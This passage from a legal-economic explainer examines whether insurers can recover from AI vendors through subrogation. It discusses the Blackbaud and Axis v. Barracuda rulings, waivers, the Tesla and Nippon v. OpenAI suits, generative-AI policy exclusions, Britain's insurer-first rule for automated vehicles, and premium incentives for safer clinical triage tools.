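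Malpractice insurers would find it harder to pool claims over missed bleeds. Seitz distinguished Blackbaud's clients from the patients in earlier New York cases, in which health care organisations sued tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. Courts dismissed those suits because the organisations had not identified the patients, whose injuries were all different. A malpractice insurer could name the patients, and they would all blame the same defect, but whether a faster diagnosis would have saved them is a separate question for each patient.

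Blackbaud had also promised its clients specific safeguards, so the insurers could still sue over those promises after losing their negligence claims. Mack's data suggest that few AI vendors make such promises.

Other insurers have sued technology companies over data breaches, usually for larger sums. Ace American sued the software company Accellion after a Boston law firm paid more than $2 million in ransom, and the case settled in December 2022. In September 2025 Ace brought a $500,000 claim against a cloud provider and a security monitoring firm over an attack on a staffing company. Allied World is trying to recover more than $1 million from Change Healthcare, a health care technology company, after paying a dental insurer's losses, according to Insurance Business' *Allied World sues Change Healthcare for $1M-plus over 2024 ransomware fallout*.

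### A contract that failed at one condition

The Blackbaud insurers had covered their policyholders' own costs. Axis Insurance lost a case in November 2025 that is closer to the malpractice insurer's position, because it began with claims by injured third parties.

Zoll, a medical device company, bought email services from Fusion, which used archiving technology from Barracuda Networks. A breach at Barracuda exposed the health information of Zoll's patients. The patients sued Zoll, which settled and then pursued both Fusion and Barracuda. Fusion's insurer, Axis, acquired Zoll's and Fusion's claims against Barracuda, but the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected them all.

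Zoll had no contract with Barracuda, so Axis relied on equitable indemnity, a right to repayment that courts recognise even without a contract. Judge Gelpí (2025) explained in *Axis Insurance Company v. Barracuda Networks, Inc* that Massachusetts allows this only to a blameless party that the law holds responsible for someone else's wrong, such as an employer or a shop that sells a defective product. Zoll was not legally responsible for Barracuda's mistakes just because it had hired Fusion, which had hired Barracuda.

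Axis also lost its claim based on Fusion's contract with Barracuda. The contract let Fusion resell the technology only if its customer contracts contained suitable limits on liability, and its contract with Zoll did not. Axis argued that Barracuda had given up this condition by never using its right to audit Fusion's contracts, but the court held that a party does not give up a right by staying silent about it.

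To recover from a vendor, an insurer needs its policyholder to have had a contract with the vendor and to have met the contract's conditions. Two insurance lawyers writing in Claims Journal find only the first requirement in the Axis and Travelers rulings, but Fusion had a contract and it was not enough. By the time the insurer reads the contract, it is too late to fix a breach of its conditions.

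The same chain exists in clinical AI when a triage vendor builds its tool on another company's model. The model's developer could require the vendor to limit liability in every hospital contract. If the vendor forgot to include the limit in one contract, the developer might owe the vendor's insurer nothing for that hospital's patients. The hospital, like Zoll, would have no contract with the developer.

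A radiology practice that never signed the vendor's licence might also lack a contract claim. But if the vendor is itself liable to the patient, the practice's insurer could still seek contribution. The court did not consider that route in the Axis appeal.

### Waivers of subrogation

A contract can also remove the insurer's claim directly through a waiver of subrogation, in which two companies agree not to hold each other liable for losses that insurance covers. If the hospital waives these claims against the vendor, its insurer can't bring them either. Davis quotes a typical construction contract clause that rules out liability to the other party and to "any insurance company (by way of subrogation or otherwise)".

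Waivers are common in construction because they let a project continue while the insurers absorb the loss. They create a problem for AI tools because the party that signs the waiver does not pay for it. A fully insured hospital loses nothing right away by waiving its claim against the triage vendor, because the $330,000 would have gone to its insurer. The hospital has little reason to resist the clause, especially if the vendor offers a discount for it.

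The insurer can protect itself when it writes the policy, by banning waivers or charging more for them. Davis expects insurers to do this and warns that signing a waiver may put a policyholder's cover at risk. A hospital that signed one without checking its policy could lose both its insurer's payment and its claim against the vendor.

### Have insurers sued AI vendors?

The clearest example is a suit over a fire truck that a Tesla on Autopilot hit in Contra Costa County, California, in February 2023, the crash behind *Mendoza v. Tesla*. The county's insurer sued Tesla for the damage to the truck. According to *Insurance Provider Sues Tesla Over Crash Into Fire Truck*, the insurer alleged that Tesla knew its vision system could not tell emergency vehicles with flashing lights from other vehicles. This is a first-party claim, since the insurer paid for its own policyholder's truck. The county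 was a bystander, so no licence or cap limited the claim.

The insurer's complaint closely followed the one the driver's family had already filed, and at least one sentence matched. Copying another plaintiff's work is a cheap way to bring a claim that might not be worth investigating from scratch. But because Tesla settled with the family, the insurer has no verdict on the same crash to cite.

An insurer has also sued OpenAI, but to recover its own losses. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) accused OpenAI of interfering with a contract, practising law without a licence and abusing the court process through ChatGPT. A woman who had settled a disability claim with Nippon used ChatGPT to try to reopen it, and Nippon had to pay lawyers to respond to her filings. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *Nippon Life Sues OpenAI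 Alleging ChatGPT Engaged in Unauthorized Practice of Law*. In May 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026)). Nippon is not suing on the basis of a policyholder's rights, so the result will be of little help in understanding subrogation.

There is no prominent case of a malpractice insurer suing the maker of a clinical AI tool. This fits the calculation for a single missed bleed but is weak evidence for it, because clinical AI is fairly new, malpractice claims take years to resolve, and an insurer may have settled with a vendor privately.

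### When the insurer drops out

Insurers are also preparing to stop covering some AI losses. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for 2026 general liability policies. According to Honigman, these exclusions remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" that arises out of generative AI. Their definition of generative AI includes almost any system that can produce text, images, audio, video or code.

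CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report, says more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April report in The Information, a technology news site, that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion, but the approval rate does not show how many policies contain one. CSIS says most existing business policies are still generally taken to cover AI, and that the next round of renewals could change that.

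The standard exclusion might not affect our patient. The triage tool labels a scan as normal and moves it down a list, which arguably doesn't count as generating anything, but drafting the radiologist's report would. Doctors also have separate malpractice policies. Honigman warns that professional policies may exclude claims over reliance on another company's AI tool, so the radiologist would have to check the malpractice policy too.

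If a professional loses cover, the effect on the vendor depends on the professional's assets and on the liability rule. For example, a clinic might have $400,000 and no insurance for AI errors. The patient has a 50% chance of winning against the clinic and, independently, a 20% chance of winning against the vendor. If he sues only the clinic, his expected recovery is $200,000. Under joint and several liability, suing the vendor too raises it to $360,000. That gain of $160,000 is larger than the $100,000 he would gain if the clinic were fully insured, so his lawyer has more reason to sue the vendor. Under several liability, adding the vendor is worth $66,000 whether or not the clinic is insured, and the patient bears whatever the clinic cannot pay.

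If the patient sues only the clinic, the vendor faces less risk of a claim than before. The clinic would pay $400,000, less than its own $670,000 share, so it would have no right to contribution. With no insurer to pay the rest, only the patient would have a claim against the vendor.

If a large hospital paid the whole $1 million itself, it would have the same $330,000 claim its insurer would have had, but it would be in a worse position to pursue it. If a hundred hospitals each run 1,000 scans a year through the tool, each can expect one missed bleed about every ten years. An insurer covering thirty of them would see about three a year, so it is the party most likely to notice that the tool keeps failing, and it would have enough claims to make a pooled lawsuit worth the cost.

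Exclusions could still make hospitals choose tools more carefully. A hospital that bears its own losses would keep the saving from the vendor's fix, at least $33,500 a year, so it would have a reason to pay more for a tool it could verify was safer.

Vendors are losing cover as well. Honigman reports that the policies technology companies buy for professional errors often exclude losses from hallucinations. If a hospital negotiates an indemnity, the vendor may have no insurance to fund it. Being named on the vendor's policy would not help the hospital either if that policy excludes AI errors.

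### Britain's insurer-first rule for automated vehicles

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured, including the person in the driver's seat. Injured people do not have to prove that the car was defective or that anyone was careless.

The insurer can then recover from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer, and has two years to sue. The Act gives it the victim's claim but does not make that claim easier to prove, so it still has to show negligence or a defect. The insurer can refuse to pay an insured person whose own injury resulted from tampering with the software or from failing to install an update that they should have known was critical to safety. It also owes nothing to a person in charge of the car if the accident was wholly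 due to their carelessness in letting it drive itself when it should not have.

The rule protects victims whether or not the insurer sues anyone. Its effect on the manufacturer depends on whether the insurer finds a suit worthwhile, which seems more likely here than in the missed-bleed case. If no human driver shares the blame, the insurer can claim the whole loss from the manufacturer. For a $1 million injury with a 40% chance of success, the claim has an expected value of $400,000, more than the $250,000 cost of the suit. Most crashes do far less damage, so insurers would need to pool claims, which a company that insures thousands of cars of the same model could do.

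For the triage tool, an insurer-first rule would spare the patient a dispute over whether the radiologist was negligent. But the insurer would still not pursue the vendor if it could recover only the vendor's 33% share.

There is almost no evidence of how British insurers use the right. The liability rules took effect in 2021 but applied only to vehicles on a government list, which was still empty when Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. That Act keeps the insurer-first rule and applies it to vehicles authorised under a scheme that the government planned to have fully running in the second half of 2027.

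### Whether premiums reward safer tools

An insurer that never sues the vendor could still make it more careful by charging hospitals less when they use a safer tool. Suppose the hospitals' insurers pay for every missed bleed in the triage example. Each hospital's expected losses are $100,000 a year without the fix and $50,000 with it. The vendor saves no damages by making the fix, so it would have to recover the full $2.5 million by charging each of the hundred hospitals $25,000 more. A hospital whose premium fell by the full $50,000 could easily afford that.

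Insurers would find it hard to set such a discount from claims alone. A single hospital would have one missed bleed every ten years without the fix and one every twenty years with it, so its own record would provide almost no evidence of the fix's effect. An insurer covering all hundred hospitals could see injuries fall from about ten a year to five, but only after the vendor had made the change, and only if its claims files recorded which tool each hospital used.

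The alternative is to assess the tool before anyone is hurt. US car insurers did this by funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. CSIS argues that AI insurers are far from being able to do the same, because they often cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether they have the safeguards they describe. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such claims. Insurers that cannot tell careful customers from careless ones will charge both similar premiums.

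Insurers also worry that one faulty model could injure patients at many hospitals at once. The same risk is the vendor's best argument for a liability cap. It gives insurers a reason to limit or exclude AI cover regardless of the average error rate, and restrictions made for that reason don't reward a vendor for lowering the rate.

For a few specialist products, insurers do assess the tool or how customers manage it. CSIS reports that Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance, and that underwriters at Beazley ask about AI governance before offering cover. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. Limits on such policies reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer. None of these examples shows a hospital, law firm or other professional user paying a lower premium because it chose a more accurate tool.
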